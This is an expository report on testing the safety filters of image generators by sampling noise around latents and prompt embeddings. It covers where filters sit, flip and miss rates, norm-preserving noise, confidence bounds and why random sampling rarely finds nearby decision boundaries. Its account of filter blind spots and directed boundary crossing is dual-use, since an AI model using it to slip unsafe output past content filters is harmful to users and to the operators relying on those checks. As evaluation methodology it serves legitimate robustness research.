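# Neighbourhood sampling in latent space for testing the safety filters of generative models

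## What is perturbed and what the filter judges

Neighbourhood sampling tests the safety filter of a generative model, the component that blocks or passes a request, a half-finished output or a finished one. The model produces each output from arrays of numbers. The tester adds random noise of a fixed size to one of these arrays, runs the model again, and notes whether the filter's decision has changed. Repeating this many times shows how the filter behaves around a single output. No standard procedure goes by this name. The ideas and evidence come from work on classifier robustness, image generators, concept erasure (removing a concept from a trained generator) and the refusals of language models.

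Suppose a tester types "two boxers in a ring" into an image generator and the filter passes the resulting picture. The tester then makes a hundred variants, each by nudging the numbers behind the original picture in a new random direction. The filter passes 94 and blocks six. The six may show a bleeding boxer, in which case the filter was right to block them, or they may look the same as the original, in which case the filter is erratic near that picture. Some of the 94 may also show blood that the filter missed. The counts alone don't distinguish these possibilities. One also has to know which numbers the tester changed and which numbers the filter read.

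### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Stability AI released in 2022, is far behind current image generators, but researchers still test on it. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran two of their guardrails on it in *Not Safe for All*, an audit of how image-generator filters treat English dialects. The model is a latent diffusion model, which builds the picture in a compressed array, the latent, and turns that array into pixels only at the end. Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* explains each part of the pipeline.

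A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and pads the list to 77 tokens. The text encoder is part of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. It gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, adds a vector for the token's position, and passes the list through a transformer. The output is the prompt embedding, which has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. Separately, a random number generator started from a seed fills the starting latent with 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers of Gaussian noise.

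Then comes denoising. At each of, say, 30 steps a network estimates the noise in the latent, and a scheduler removes part of it. The network makes the estimate twice, once with the prompt embedding and once with the embedding of an empty prompt, and the pipeline combines the two:

estimate = empty + 7.5 × (prompt − empty)

The factor 7.5 is the notebook's guidance scale, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into a 512 × 512 picture with three colour channels, which has 786,432 numbers, 48 times as many as the latent. With the prompt, the seed and the settings held fixed, the pipeline returns the same picture each time, so a tester can attribute any difference to the added noise.

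Adding noise to the starting latent changes the model's output for the same request, whereas adding noise to the prompt embedding changes the request itself. The shifted embedding almost certainly matches nothing a user could type, because there are only finitely many 77-token prompts and the shift is random. A fault found by perturbing the embedding is real, but only someone with access to the pipeline's internals can trigger it directly.

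The effect of a given radius (the Euclidean length of the noise) also depends on where the noise is added, so a radius is hard to interpret unless that place is stated. The pipeline multiplies the random starting latent by about 14 before the first step, so noise of length 1 added before that multiplication has a length of about 14 after it. A change in the prompt embedding changes the prompt-conditioned estimate, and the guidance formula multiplies the change in the estimate by 7.5.

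A tester who has a picture but not the latent that produced it can also start from the picture. The notebook encodes a photograph into a latent, adds the amount of noise for step 10 of 50, and denoises from there. The result keeps some of the photograph's colours and structure, but adding more noise makes it less like the photograph.

### Where the filters sit

Filters can sit at four points along this pipeline. A text classifier can check the prompt. One that Kim and colleagues audited, NSFW-T, is open source and built on the small language model DistilBERT. An image classifier can check the finished picture, and deployed products often check both prompt and picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks a request against policy before it reaches the image generator, and a separate monitoring model that then examines the input text, any uploaded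 images and the output picture.

The embedding and the latents lie between the two ends. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early filter on the embedding. Its operator keeps a list of forbidden concepts, such as "murder". A trained layer maps each concept and the prompt embedding into a shared space, giving more weight to the tokens relevant to the concept. The filter blocks the prompt if its cosine distance to any listed concept falls below a threshold. The operator can add a concept without retraining. The filter in *SafeGuider* (2025) is simpler. It takes the single vector of 768 numbers at the end of the prompt and uses it to compute a probability that the prompt is safe.

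Noise can affect a filter's verdict only if it enters the pipeline before the filter. If the tester perturbs the starting latent a hundred times, a filter on the prompt or the embedding receives the same input each time and returns the same verdict, so its perfect stability is an artefact of the set-up. The same is true of a text classifier when the noise is added to the embedding, after the classifier has processed the prompt.

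Even a filter that reads the perturbed array may receive only a small part of the noise. Suppose the tester spreads noise of length *r* evenly over all 59,136 numbers of the embedding. The single end-of-prompt vector then carries noise of length about *r*/√77, or 0.11*r*. A filter that first averages the 77 token vectors receives only about *r*/77, or 0.013*r*, because independent errors largely cancel in an average. The denoising network receives all of the noise. The picture can therefore change a lot while the filter's input barely changes, and an unchanged verdict may result more from the averaging than from accurate classification of the content.

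### Inner and outer guardrails in a 2026 system

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report from Alibaba, compares the two arrangements on five current open-weight generators. The outer guardrail consists of a text classifier for the prompt and an image classifier for the finished picture. The inner guardrail, also called InGuard, works on the generator's internal arrays and has three parts.

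The first part averages the token vectors of the prompt embedding and grades the prompt for pornography (0 to 5), gore (0 to 5) and a few protected cartoon characters (0 to 7). The grades determine whether the prompt is blocked, edited or left alone. The thresholds differ between generators. A prompt with gore grade 2 is blocked on Qwen-Image-2512 but edited on Z-Image-Turbo, where only grade 5 leads to a block.

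The editing component, SAGE, holds a list of 34 unwanted concepts. For each token of the user's prompt it replaces that token, encodes the prompt again, and measures how much of the averaged embedding lies outside the directions of the relevant concepts. A token whose replacement leaves an unusually large remainder counts as suspect. SAGE then blends the token's vector *p* with a cleaned version *p̂*, from which it has projected the concept directions away:

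new vector = (1 − γ) *p* + γ *p̂*

Here γ lies between 0 and 1 and rises smoothly with the suspicion. An older rule switched from no cleaning to full cleaning at a threshold, so it could fully clean one token and leave an almost identical one unchanged.

Partway through denoising, a detector checks every request that passed the first grading. The latent is still visibly noisy at that stage, so the detector takes a forecast of the clean latent as its input. With *t* running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean), the forecast is *x* + (1 − *t*)*v*, where *x* is the current latent and *v* is the velocity the network has just predicted for it. On Z-Image-Turbo, the check comes after the fourth of nine steps. Across the five generators, the detector's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, is 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points lower than the image classifier's. Stopping a request at this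 point avoids at least half of the denoising steps.

If a sampling test of this design adds noise before the grading, a small perturbation can raise a prompt from pornography grade 2 to grade 3, which triggers the editing and changes the picture. Variants that are close in the embedding may then produce dissimilar pictures, and the tester is probing both the filter and a modified generator.

### A score, a threshold and a verdict

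The safety checker released with the original Stable Diffusion is long out of date as a safeguard, but it shows how a filter reaches a decision more clearly than its successors do. It came without documentation, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues reconstructed its workings from the public code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The checker passes the finished image through CLIP's image encoder and compares the resulting embedding with 17 stored embeddings, each representing a sensitive concept. It compares them by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and increases as their directions get closer. Each concept has its own threshold.

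Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reprints the relevant lines of code. For each concept the checker computes

score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

and rounds the result to three decimals. If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the user gets a black picture. The adjustment is normally zero. Before the 17 comparisons, however, the checker compares the picture with three "special care" concepts. A match with one of these does not block anything by itself, but it sets the adjustment to 0.01, which amounts to lowering all 17 thresholds by that much.

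In an invented example, a concept has a threshold of 0.200 and a picture has a similarity of 0.195 to it, so the picture scores −0.005 and passes. A second picture has the same similarity but also matches a special-care concept, which raises its score to +0.005, so the checker blocks it. The decision boundary, the surface on which the verdict changes, can therefore have steps in it. The verdict also doesn't show how close a picture came to being blocked. Pictures that score −0.001 and −0.150 both pass, though a small change might get the first one blocked.

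Boykis encountered the checker when a harmless request for dolphins returned a black image. In such cases, the code prints a warning that suggests trying a different prompt or seed. A different seed gives a different starting latent, so the advice implies that the checker's result may change even if the prompt stays the same.

Text classifiers have the same structure. Kim and colleagues tested NSFW-T, which has a threshold of 0.5, on a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it, and the description scored 0.07. When they reworded it in African American Vernacular English without changing the content, the score rose to 0.69, which changed the verdict from pass to block.

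### Three questions in one test

In the example of the two boxers, suppose someone labels the hundred variants without seeing the filter's verdicts and marks eight as unsafe. Of the six pictures the filter blocked, five are among those eight and one is harmless. Suppose two other filters are also run on the same hundred pictures, one that never blocks anything and one that always agrees with the labels.

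| Filter | Unsafe rate | Miss rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks five unsafe pictures and one harmless one | 8% | 37.5% | 6% |
| Blocks nothing | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| Agrees with every label | 8% | 0% | 8% |

The unsafe rate is the share of variants labelled unsafe, the miss rate is the share of unsafe variants that the filter passes, and the flip rate is the share of all variants whose verdict differs from the original's. Ranking the filters by flip rate alone would put the useless filter at the top and the perfect one at the bottom. A flip is evidence against a filter only when the variant has the same label as the original, as with the one harmless picture here.

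Whether unsafe pictures lie nearby depends on the generator, and a filter can look good simply because its generator rarely produces anything that should be blocked. OpenAI's card for its GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model shows how much this can vary. An unsafe picture would have reached the user on 0.52% of prompts designed to elicit sexual pictures and on 0.35% of political prompts. These rates are close, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, whereas 90.4% of the political prompts produced a safe picture without needing a block.

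It is harder to tell from such figures whether the filter catches unsafe pictures. Over all categories, 21.9% of the prompts ended in a block and 1.09% in an unsafe picture. OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked whenever its safeguards stopped it, sometimes before any picture existed, and nobody knows how many of the blocked prompts would have produced something unsafe. Dividing the two percentages gives just under 5%, but for this reason the result can't be taken as the filter's miss rate.

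Measuring a miss rate requires a label for every picture from a source other than the filter, and the labelling error must be smaller than the differences under study. Kim and colleagues used two separate image classifiers. Wang and colleagues used a large multimodal model, Qwen3.7-Plus, and a manual audit of roughly 1,000 pictures put its accuracy above 98%. On Z-Image-Turbo, the safety rate, meaning the share of requests left without an unsafe picture, was 98.18% with the outer guardrail and 98.23% with InGuard. This difference of 0.05 percentage points means little when up to 2% of the labels may be wrong. The difference in benign requests blocked or altered, 9.93% against 2.63%, is large enough to take more seriously.

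Neither figure measures whether the verdict is stable. Wang and colleagues generated every picture with the same random seed, 42, so each prompt had one starting latent per generator and no neighbours. Kim and colleagues gave both wordings of a prompt the same seed, so the starting noise could not cause a difference between the guarded pictures. A latent-space test instead keeps the wording fixed and varies the noise.

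Their audit nevertheless gives a reason for caution about measuring stability with random noise. They added random typos to the standard-English prompts until the CLIP embedding had moved about as far as the dialect version had moved it. The dialect wording changed the filters' block rate by up to 28.29 percentage points more than the typos did. The audit tested text filters with changes of wording rather than sampled latents, but in latent space too, two shifts of the same size can have very different effects on a verdict.

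## Drawing a neighbourhood and scoring the verdicts

To sample a neighbourhood, the tester starts from one generated picture and needs its prompt, the starting latent *z* that led to it, and the filter's verdict on it. The test then runs as a loop.

1. Draw a vector *g* with as many numbers as *z*, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Divide *g* by its length and multiply it by the chosen radius *r*.
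3. Add the result to *z*.
4. Run the generator from the new latent, leaving the prompt and all other settings as they were.
5. Run the filter and record its verdict, along with the score behind the verdict if the filter gives one.
6. Have a person or a separate classifier label the picture as safe or unsafe without seeing the verdict.
7. Return to step 1 until the planned number of neighbours, *n*, is complete.

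The normal distribution in step 1 makes the noise isotropic, because the probability of a vector *g* depends only on its length. If the tester drew each number uniformly from −1 to 1, the noise would favour directions towards the corners of a cube. To test the prompt embedding, the tester runs the same loop on it and keeps the starting latent fixed.

Some samplers add fresh noise at every denoising step, so the picture changes even at radius zero. A deterministic sampler such as DDIM avoids this, and a few runs with *r* = 0 will show whether anything else in the pipeline is random. In their work on *CCS*, a method for generating pictures around a chosen one, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that with DDIM the change in the output grows almost linearly with the noise at small and moderate scales. According to their analysis, the rate depends on the direction of the noise and the starting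 latent. Two neighbours at the same radius can therefore differ from the original picture by quite different amounts.

### Three kinds of noise and one shell

Step 2 puts every neighbour at the same distance from the original. A tester could also skip the rescaling and add σ*g*, where σ sets the size of the noise, or draw points uniformly from the whole ball of radius *r*. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) chose Gaussian noise in *Persistent Classification*, a study of image classifiers, and expected no great difference from sampling in a ball. In high dimensions, all three methods place nearly every point in the same thin shell, provided the tester matches the radii.

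The squared length of a Gaussian noise vector is a sum of *d* squared numbers, which average σ² each. Large and small terms mostly offset one another, so the length stays close to σ√*d*, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ however large *d* is. Song and colleagues give an example with 50,000 dimensions, where the squared length has a more than 99.9% chance of falling within 2.5% of its expected value.

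Almost all points drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional ball lie in a thin shell near its surface, because the volume of a ball in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*-th power of its radius. The share of the volume within 99.9% of the radius is 0.999 to the power *d*, or about 8 parts in 100 million for the 16,384 numbers of Stable Diffusion's starting latent. A sample from a ball of radius 12.8 will in practice contain no point at distance 6 from the centre, so a tester interested in that distance has to test it separately.

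Bell and colleagues measure how much noise a point tolerates before its classification becomes unstable. They call a point (γ, σ)-stable if at least a share γ of its Gaussian neighbours receive the same class as the point itself. The point's γ-persistence is the largest σ up to which it remains stable. They mostly set γ to 0.7 and estimate the persistence by bisection. They start with one σ at which the point is stable and one at which it is not, test a value in between, and keep the half of the interval in which stability is lost. Applied to a filter with γ at 0.7, the method would look for the noise level at which the flip rate reaches 30%. Bisection can miss the lowest such level if verdicts become unstable at a small radius and settle again further out, so it is safer to measure a few smaller radii as well.

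*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) uses the shell argument to justify sampling only at a fixed radius. Its "prediction-change stress" is in effect a flip rate for image classifiers. The paper draws 1,000 points on a sphere around each picture and computes the share that the classifier assigns to a different class. It presents the average of these shares as an approximation to the probability that the ball contains any point with a different class, but the average measures only how common changes are under the chosen noise. If one point in a million changes class, the ball certainly contains such a point, yet the flip rate is 0.0001%, and 1,000 draws can miss so rare a change.

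### Keeping a latent at its normal length

A normal starting latent for Stable Diffusion has 16,384 dimensions and a length of about √16,384 = 128. The variance of the length is about 0.5 (Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2023, *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*), so the standard deviation is about 0.7. About 99.5% of starting latents therefore have lengths between 126 and 130, and the generator was trained on very few latents outside this range.

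Adding noise of length *r* makes the latent longer. Two random vectors with 16,384 numbers are almost at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/128), so by Pythagoras the new length is close to √(128² + *r*²).

| σ | Length of the noise | Length of the new latent | Excess over 128, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.8 | 128.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 131.9 | 5.6 |
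| 0.5 | 64 | 143.1 | 21 |
| 1 | 128 | 181.0 | 75 |

At σ = 0.1, the increase of 0.6 is within the ordinary variation. At σ = 1, the latent is far longer than any the generator was trained on. Changing the type of noise does not avoid this increase. Song and colleagues prove that any random noise with mean zero raises the expected squared length by exactly the total variance of the noise.

Samuel and colleagues changed a latent's length while keeping its direction, and found that picture quality fell as the length moved away from 128 in either direction. The decline was visible by eye and showed up in two measures, FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and the share of pictures in which a trained classifier recognised the requested object. In a second experiment they averaged between 3 and 25 latents, which shortens the result considerably, and the classifier recognised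 the object in none of the pictures generated from the average. Stretching the same average back to a normal length raised the share to 27.95%. A latent can still be poor at the right length, since their own averaging method, which takes account of length throughout, reached 67.24%.

Large plain noise therefore mixes two effects in a filter test. If the filter blocks a smeared picture from a latent of length 181, it has reacted to an image that ordinary use of the generator would hardly ever produce.

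A small change to step 3 removes the problem. Instead of adding noise to the whole of *z*, the tester shrinks *z* a little first:

*z′* = √(1 − ε²) *z* + ε*g*

Here *g* is the Gaussian vector from step 1, without rescaling, and ε lies between 0 and 1. If the numbers in *z* and *g* are independent and have variance 1, each number in *z′* has variance (1 − ε²) + ε² = 1. The new latent then follows the same distribution as an ordinary one, which is a stronger property than having the right length. Its distance from the original is about 128 × √(2 − 2√(1 − ε²)), or 12.8 for ε = 0.1 and 66 for ε = 0.5. At ε = 1 nothing of *z* is left and the distance is 181, the typical distance between two unrelated latents. A radius of 12.8 is about 7% of that distance.

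In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) test classifiers rather than filters and compute a neighbour as (*z* + ε*g*)/√(1 + ε²). This gives the same family of neighbours on a different scale. Their ε has no upper limit, and their ε = 1 corresponds to about 0.71 in the formula above, so a published ε is hard to interpret without its formula. They also point out that the distribution is preserved only if the noise is Gaussian. The original latent must also be a typical draw, which a latent recovered from a photograph may not be.

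With this formula, the distance still varies slightly between draws. To fix both the distance and the length exactly, a tester can remove the part of *g* that points along *z*, add a step of fixed size in the remaining direction, and scale the result back to the length of *z*. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) uses these operations to steer a generator towards its prompt. It takes the direction from the difference between the network's outputs with and without the prompt, whereas a neighbourhood sample would use a random direction.

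Another test of whether altered latents are realistic is how much their distribution overlaps with that of normal latents. *Synthetic Shifts to Initial Seed Vector Exposes the Brittle Nature* (2023), a robustness test of diffusion models, kept this overlap above 80% for every scaled shift it evaluated and above 90% for most. The overlap appears to refer to individual latent values, and if so, it is weak evidence that the latent as a whole is realistic. For example, multiplying every number in the latent by 1.1 leaves an overlap of about 95% for each number. But it also raises the latent's length from 128 to 141, about 18 standard deviations above normal, so the altered and normal latents hardly overlap when compared as whole arrays.

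### Noise on a prompt embedding

The pipeline draws the starting latent from a distribution that its designers chose, so the tester knows which latents are normal. Prompt embeddings have no such known distribution. The text encoder computes each embedding from a prompt, so the spread of embeddings in use depends on how the encoder was trained and on what people type. Shrinking a noisy embedding back to its original length won't turn it into one that some prompt could have produced.

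The radius is therefore better measured relative to the embedding's length. A radius of 20 is 8% of the embedding's length if that length is 250, and 50% if it is 40. Because isotropic noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, noise of this size rotates the longer embedding by about 5 degrees and the shorter one by about 27.

The tester should also say which token positions received the noise. The prompt "two boxers in a ring" fills about seven of the 77 positions, counting the markers at its start and end, and the rest is padding. If the noise is spread evenly over the whole embedding, about nine-tenths of its squared length falls on the padding. If the tester concentrates noise of the same radius *r* on the seven positions, each receives noise 3.3 times as long, so the two tests can give quite different results.

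*SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) retrains the text encoder of an image generator so that unsafe prompts no longer produce nudity. To decide how the retraining should move the embeddings, the researchers took embeddings from the original encoder and either rotated them without changing their length (direction-only) or lengthened them without changing their direction (magnitude-only). They applied the same limit to the Euclidean size of both changes. They then generated one picture from the original embedding and one from the changed embedding.

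The test used 1,000 prompts made by captioning pornographic pictures and measured how much each change reduced the number of exposed body parts found by the detector NudeNet. With a limit of 20, the average reduction was 99.3% for the direction-only change and 35.7% for the magnitude-only change. On harmless prompts from the captioning dataset MS-COCO, both changes altered the pictures considerably, as measured by LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look.

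Direction evidently matters more than length for whether these prompts yield nudity. Hu and colleagues do not give the embeddings' own length, so it is less clear how close these embeddings still were to the original. The removal rate of 99.3% does not show that the pictures were otherwise intact, because any picture without exposed body parts counts as a success, even one that no longer shows a person. The experiment measured the generator's output and involved no separate filter. It still suggests that isotropic noise, which mostly rotates an embedding, can change the content of the picture at radii where changing only the length would leave much of it in place. Samples then need labels, because many verdicts will change correctly with the content.

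### Flips with and without a change of content

Sorting the hundred variants of the two boxers by label as well as by verdict gives four counts.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled unsafe** | 5 | 3 |
| **Labelled harmless** | 1 | 91 |

The top row gives the unsafe rate of 8% and the miss rate of 37.5%. Because the filter passed the original, the left column gives the flip rate of 6%. Five of the six flips are correct, so a tester who wants to isolate erratic behaviour can compute the flip rate only among variants with the same label as the original. Here that rate is 1 in 92, or 1.1%.

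The flip rate also depends on the filter's verdict on the original. Suppose the original had shown blood and the filter had rightly blocked it, but the hundred variants came out as in the table. The 94 variants in the right column would then count as flips, giving a flip rate of 94%, even though the filter and the variants were the same. Of these flips, 91 would be correct and three would be misses. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the original's verdict and label.

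*SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026), a method that rewrites risky prompts, defines the unsafety of a prompt as the expected score of the pictures it generates, where each picture has a score between 0 and 1. If unsafe pictures score 1 and all others score 0, this is the share of unsafe pictures over all starting latents. The unsafe rate in a neighbourhood is the same average, restricted to latents near one original.

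If the tester uses the distribution-preserving formula and repeats the test around many randomly drawn originals, the neighbours together follow the normal distribution of latents. Their average unsafe rate should then equal the prompt's ordinary unsafe rate, apart from sampling error. A clear difference points to a mistake in the noise or in the choice of originals. The tester cannot make this check with plain added noise. Lee and colleagues use a standard inequality that limits the change in expected score to the total variation distance between two distributions of pictures, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Latents of length 181 and latents of length 128 have a total variation distance of almost 1, so the inequality places almost no limit on how much the unsafe rate can change.

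### What *n* draws can establish

If the draws are independent, the number of flips follows a binomial distribution, so the tester can calculate a confidence interval for the flip rate. Six flips in 100 draws give an exact 95% interval from about 2% to 13%. The miss rate of 37.5% is based on only eight unsafe pictures, so its interval is much wider, from about 9% to 76%. At an unsafe rate of 8%, the tester would need about 1,250 draws to collect 100 unsafe pictures, so estimating the miss rate usually determines how many draws the test needs.

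The true flip rate *p* can be above zero even if no flips are observed. The probability of seeing no flip in *n* draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). No flip in 1,000 draws puts the one-sided 95% bound near 0.3%. The exact formula is better for small samples. If the filter blocks all eight unsafe variants, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 31%.

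These bounds apply only to the neighbourhood that the tester sampled, as defined by its prompt, original latent, radius and kind of noise. They do not carry over to other prompts, however many neighbours each prompt has. Suppose a tester runs 20 randomly chosen prompts with 50 neighbours each and sees no flips. For estimating the share of prompts with an unstable neighbourhood, the sample size is 20, because neighbours of the same prompt resemble one another and a filter that is stable on one is likely to be stable on the next. The exact formula with *n* = 20 gives a bound of 14% on the share of prompts for which 50 neighbours would show at least one flip. Treating the results as 1,000 independent draws would give a bound of 0.3%, which is too low for this question.

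Survey statisticians express the same point as an effective sample size. With *m* neighbours per prompt and a correlation ρ between the results for neighbours of the same prompt, *N* draws are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones when the aim is an average over prompts. For 1,000 draws in groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 39. The same draws spread over 1,000 prompts would say far more about the average flip rate, though next to nothing about any single neighbourhood.

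The ordinary binomial interval also assumes that *n* was fixed beforehand. A tester who watches the running flip rate and stops as soon as it looks good enough can invalidate the interval and will report too many good results.

### ProTIP and stopping early

*ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of when to stop sampling for text-to-image generators. The method adds typing errors to the prompt instead of perturbing its embedding directly, so every variant is something a user could type. It tests whether the generator's pictures stay the same and involves no filter, but the statistics also apply to filters.

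For a classifier, they define probabilistic robustness as the probability that a random point near the input receives the same class as the input. This is one minus the flip rate. A text-to-image generator returns a different picture for every seed, so Zhang and colleagues compare whole distributions of pictures. The robustness of a prompt *x* is

*R*(*x*) = Σ Pr(*x′*) *I*(*x′*)

where the sum runs over the misspelt versions *x′* that remain similar enough to *x* according to CLIP's text encoder. Pr(*x′*) is the probability of drawing that version, and *I*(*x′*) is 1 if its pictures have the same distribution as those of *x*, and 0 otherwise. The verification target consists of a lower bound on *R*, such as 0.8, and a confidence level at which the bound must hold.

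The procedure's outer loop misspells a set share of the words in a prompt, for instance 10%, by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing letters, and discards versions whose CLIP similarity to the original is too low. The inner loop generates pictures from the original and the misspelt prompt and scores each picture by how well it matches the original text. A one-sided statistical test then checks whether the pictures from the misspelt prompt score lower. The program runs this test at up to five stages and stops as soon as the difference is clear or unlikely to become clear. In one run with 400 misspelt versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the test classed 347 as harmless, 246 of them at the first stage.

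A typing error counts as "harmless" here if the test found no significant difference in the scores. Zhang and colleagues designed the test to have a 70% chance of detecting a drop of half a standard deviation. About three in ten typing errors that cause a drop of that size would therefore count as harmless, which raises the estimated robustness.

After each misspelt version, the outer loop updates the share classed as harmless and subtracts a safety margin. For an error probability δ, the margin is

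√[(0.6 ln(log₁.₁ *n* + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / *n*]

This is an adaptive form of Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can differ from its expected value. The adaptive form holds for all *n* at once, so the tester may check after every draw and stop whenever the result reaches the target. If the budget runs out first, the prompt fails.

Zhang and colleagues report that one prompt needed only 70 to 100 misspelt versions to meet a target of 0.8 when 10% of the words contained errors. That count looks too low. With *n* = 100 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.24, so even a perfect record gives a lower bound of 0.76. At *n* = 100 the formula can't reach 0.8 at any confidence level. The error probably comes from the base of the logarithms. Hoeffding's inequality requires natural logarithms, but the derivatives in the paper's appendix treat them as base 10, which would shrink the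 margin to 0.16. Anyone who adopts the procedure should recompute the sample sizes.

To use the outer loop on a filter, a tester would set *I* to 1 whenever the verdict stays the same. With a deterministic sampler and filter, each noisy latent gives one picture and one verdict, so the inner loop is unnecessary. However, being able to stop at any time requires many more draws. With natural logarithms and 95% confidence, it takes 146 draws without a flip to show that at least 80% of the neighbours keep their verdict. A tester who fixes the number of draws in advance and uses the exact binomial calculation needs only 14.

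## Why random samples cover so little of the neighbourhood

A tester who sees no flip in 1,000 draws can put an upper bound on the flip rate, but has looked at very little of the neighbourhood. The draws land on a sphere around the original latent, and a sphere in 16,384 dimensions has far more room than a sphere in three. A filter may fail at points close to the original that no random sample of practical size will hit. How likely this is depends mainly on the distance and shape of the decision boundary.

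### Covering a sphere with caps

To measure coverage, the tester must decide how close a sample must be to a point to cover it. A very lenient rule counts a point as covered if it is no farther from the sample than from the original. Every point on the sphere is at distance *r* from the original, and two points on the sphere are *r* apart when their directions from the original differ by 60°, so each sample covers a cap with an angular radius of 60°.

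Such a cap covers at most (√3/2)ᵈ of the sphere. With *r* set to 1, the lines from the sphere's centre to the points of the cap fill a cone with a rounded base, which takes up the same share of the ball as the cap does of the sphere. This cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √3/2, centred halfway between the sphere's centre and the middle of the cap. Volume grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, so the smaller ball has (√3/2)ᵈ times the volume of the full ball. Covering the whole sphere therefore takes at least (2/√3)ᵈ caps.

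For *d* = 3 this limit is below two caps, which is no constraint. For *d* = 100 it is about 1.8 million, and for *d* = 16,384 about 10¹⁰²³. In the last case, a thousand samples cover less than one part in 10¹⁰²⁰ of the sphere, even if the tester spaces them as evenly as possible instead of drawing them at random.

The caps are so small because random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. A random direction is a vector of length 1, so the squares of its *d* components add up to 1 and a typical component is about 1/√*d* in size. If we choose the axes so that the first one points at a given sample, the first component is the cosine of the angle between the random direction and that sample. With *d* = 16,384, this cosine is typically about 1/128 in size, which puts the angle within half a degree of 90°. About 99.7% of the sphere lies between 88.7° and 91.3° from any given sample,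 far outside its 60° cap.

Drawing more samples hardly changes this. A typical point of the sphere is 1.41*r* away from any one sample. The nearest of 1,000 random samples is still about 1.40*r* away, and the nearest of a million about 1.39*r*.

Full coverage would be necessary only if failures could occur in small, scattered pockets. If the filter's decision changes across a smooth surface, every point on the far side gets the changed decision, and a single sample there is enough to reveal the change.

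### The chance of crossing a flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near the original is flat and lies at distance δ. Only movement perpendicular to the boundary can then change the verdict. The perpendicular part of noise of length *r* is one component of a random vector, so it approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *r*/√*d*. The latent crosses the boundary if this part exceeds δ, which gives

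flip rate ≈ Φ(−√*d* · δ/*r*)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below *x*. For *r* = 12.8 and *d* = 16,384, the standard deviation is 12.8/128 = 0.1. The latent moves 12.8 in total, but usually only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary.

| Distance δ to the boundary | Share of draws that cross it | Expected draws to the first crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 6 |
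| 0.3 | 0.13% | 740 |
| 0.5 | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |
| 1 | below 10⁻²³ | over 10²³ |

A tester who knew the perpendicular direction could cross the boundary in every row with a single step slightly longer than δ. At δ = 0.5, that step is about 4% of the noise's length. Drawing more samples only slowly increases the distance at which the test is likely to find a boundary. A thousand draws have a 95% chance of producing at least one flip if the boundary is within about 0.27 of the original, and a million draws if it is within about 0.45.

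Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a general form of this for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. They define robustness to noise as the largest radius at which at most a chosen share of random points change class. For linear classifiers, this radius exceeds the distance to the boundary by a factor proportional to √*d*. For a share of 1%, the formula above gives a factor of 55 for Stable Diffusion's starting latent.

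The tester could also use longer noise vectors. At a radius of 66, the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and roughly one draw in six crosses a boundary at δ = 0.5. But pictures at that radius differ more from the original, so more of the flips will be correct responses to a change of content.

### What Sutton and colleagues proved

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give a strict bound that doesn't depend on the normal approximation. Their theorem assumes a fixed point, a flat boundary at distance δ from it, and noise that is uniform in a ball of radius *r*, with *r* at least as large as δ. In this report's notation, the probability that a noisy point lands on the other side is at most

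½ (1 − δ²/*r*²)^(*d*/2)

The bound uses similar geometry to the cap argument. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius √(*r*² − δ²), and the formula compares the volume of that half-ball with the volume of the original ball. For δ = 0.5 and *r* = 12.8, the expected number of draws is at least 540,000. The normal approximation gives 3.5 million.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that the number of draws needed to find a flip grows exponentially with the dimension *d*. This is true if the ratio δ/*r* stays the same as *d* grows. But if the tester fixes σ, the noise on each number of the latent, the radius is about σ√*d* and the flip rate becomes Φ(−δ/σ), which doesn't depend on *d*. Sutton and colleagues themselves advise care with noise whose length grows with √*d*. A high dimension therefore doesn't make random sampling fail by itself. Success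 depends on whether the boundary is less than about three σ away or much farther.

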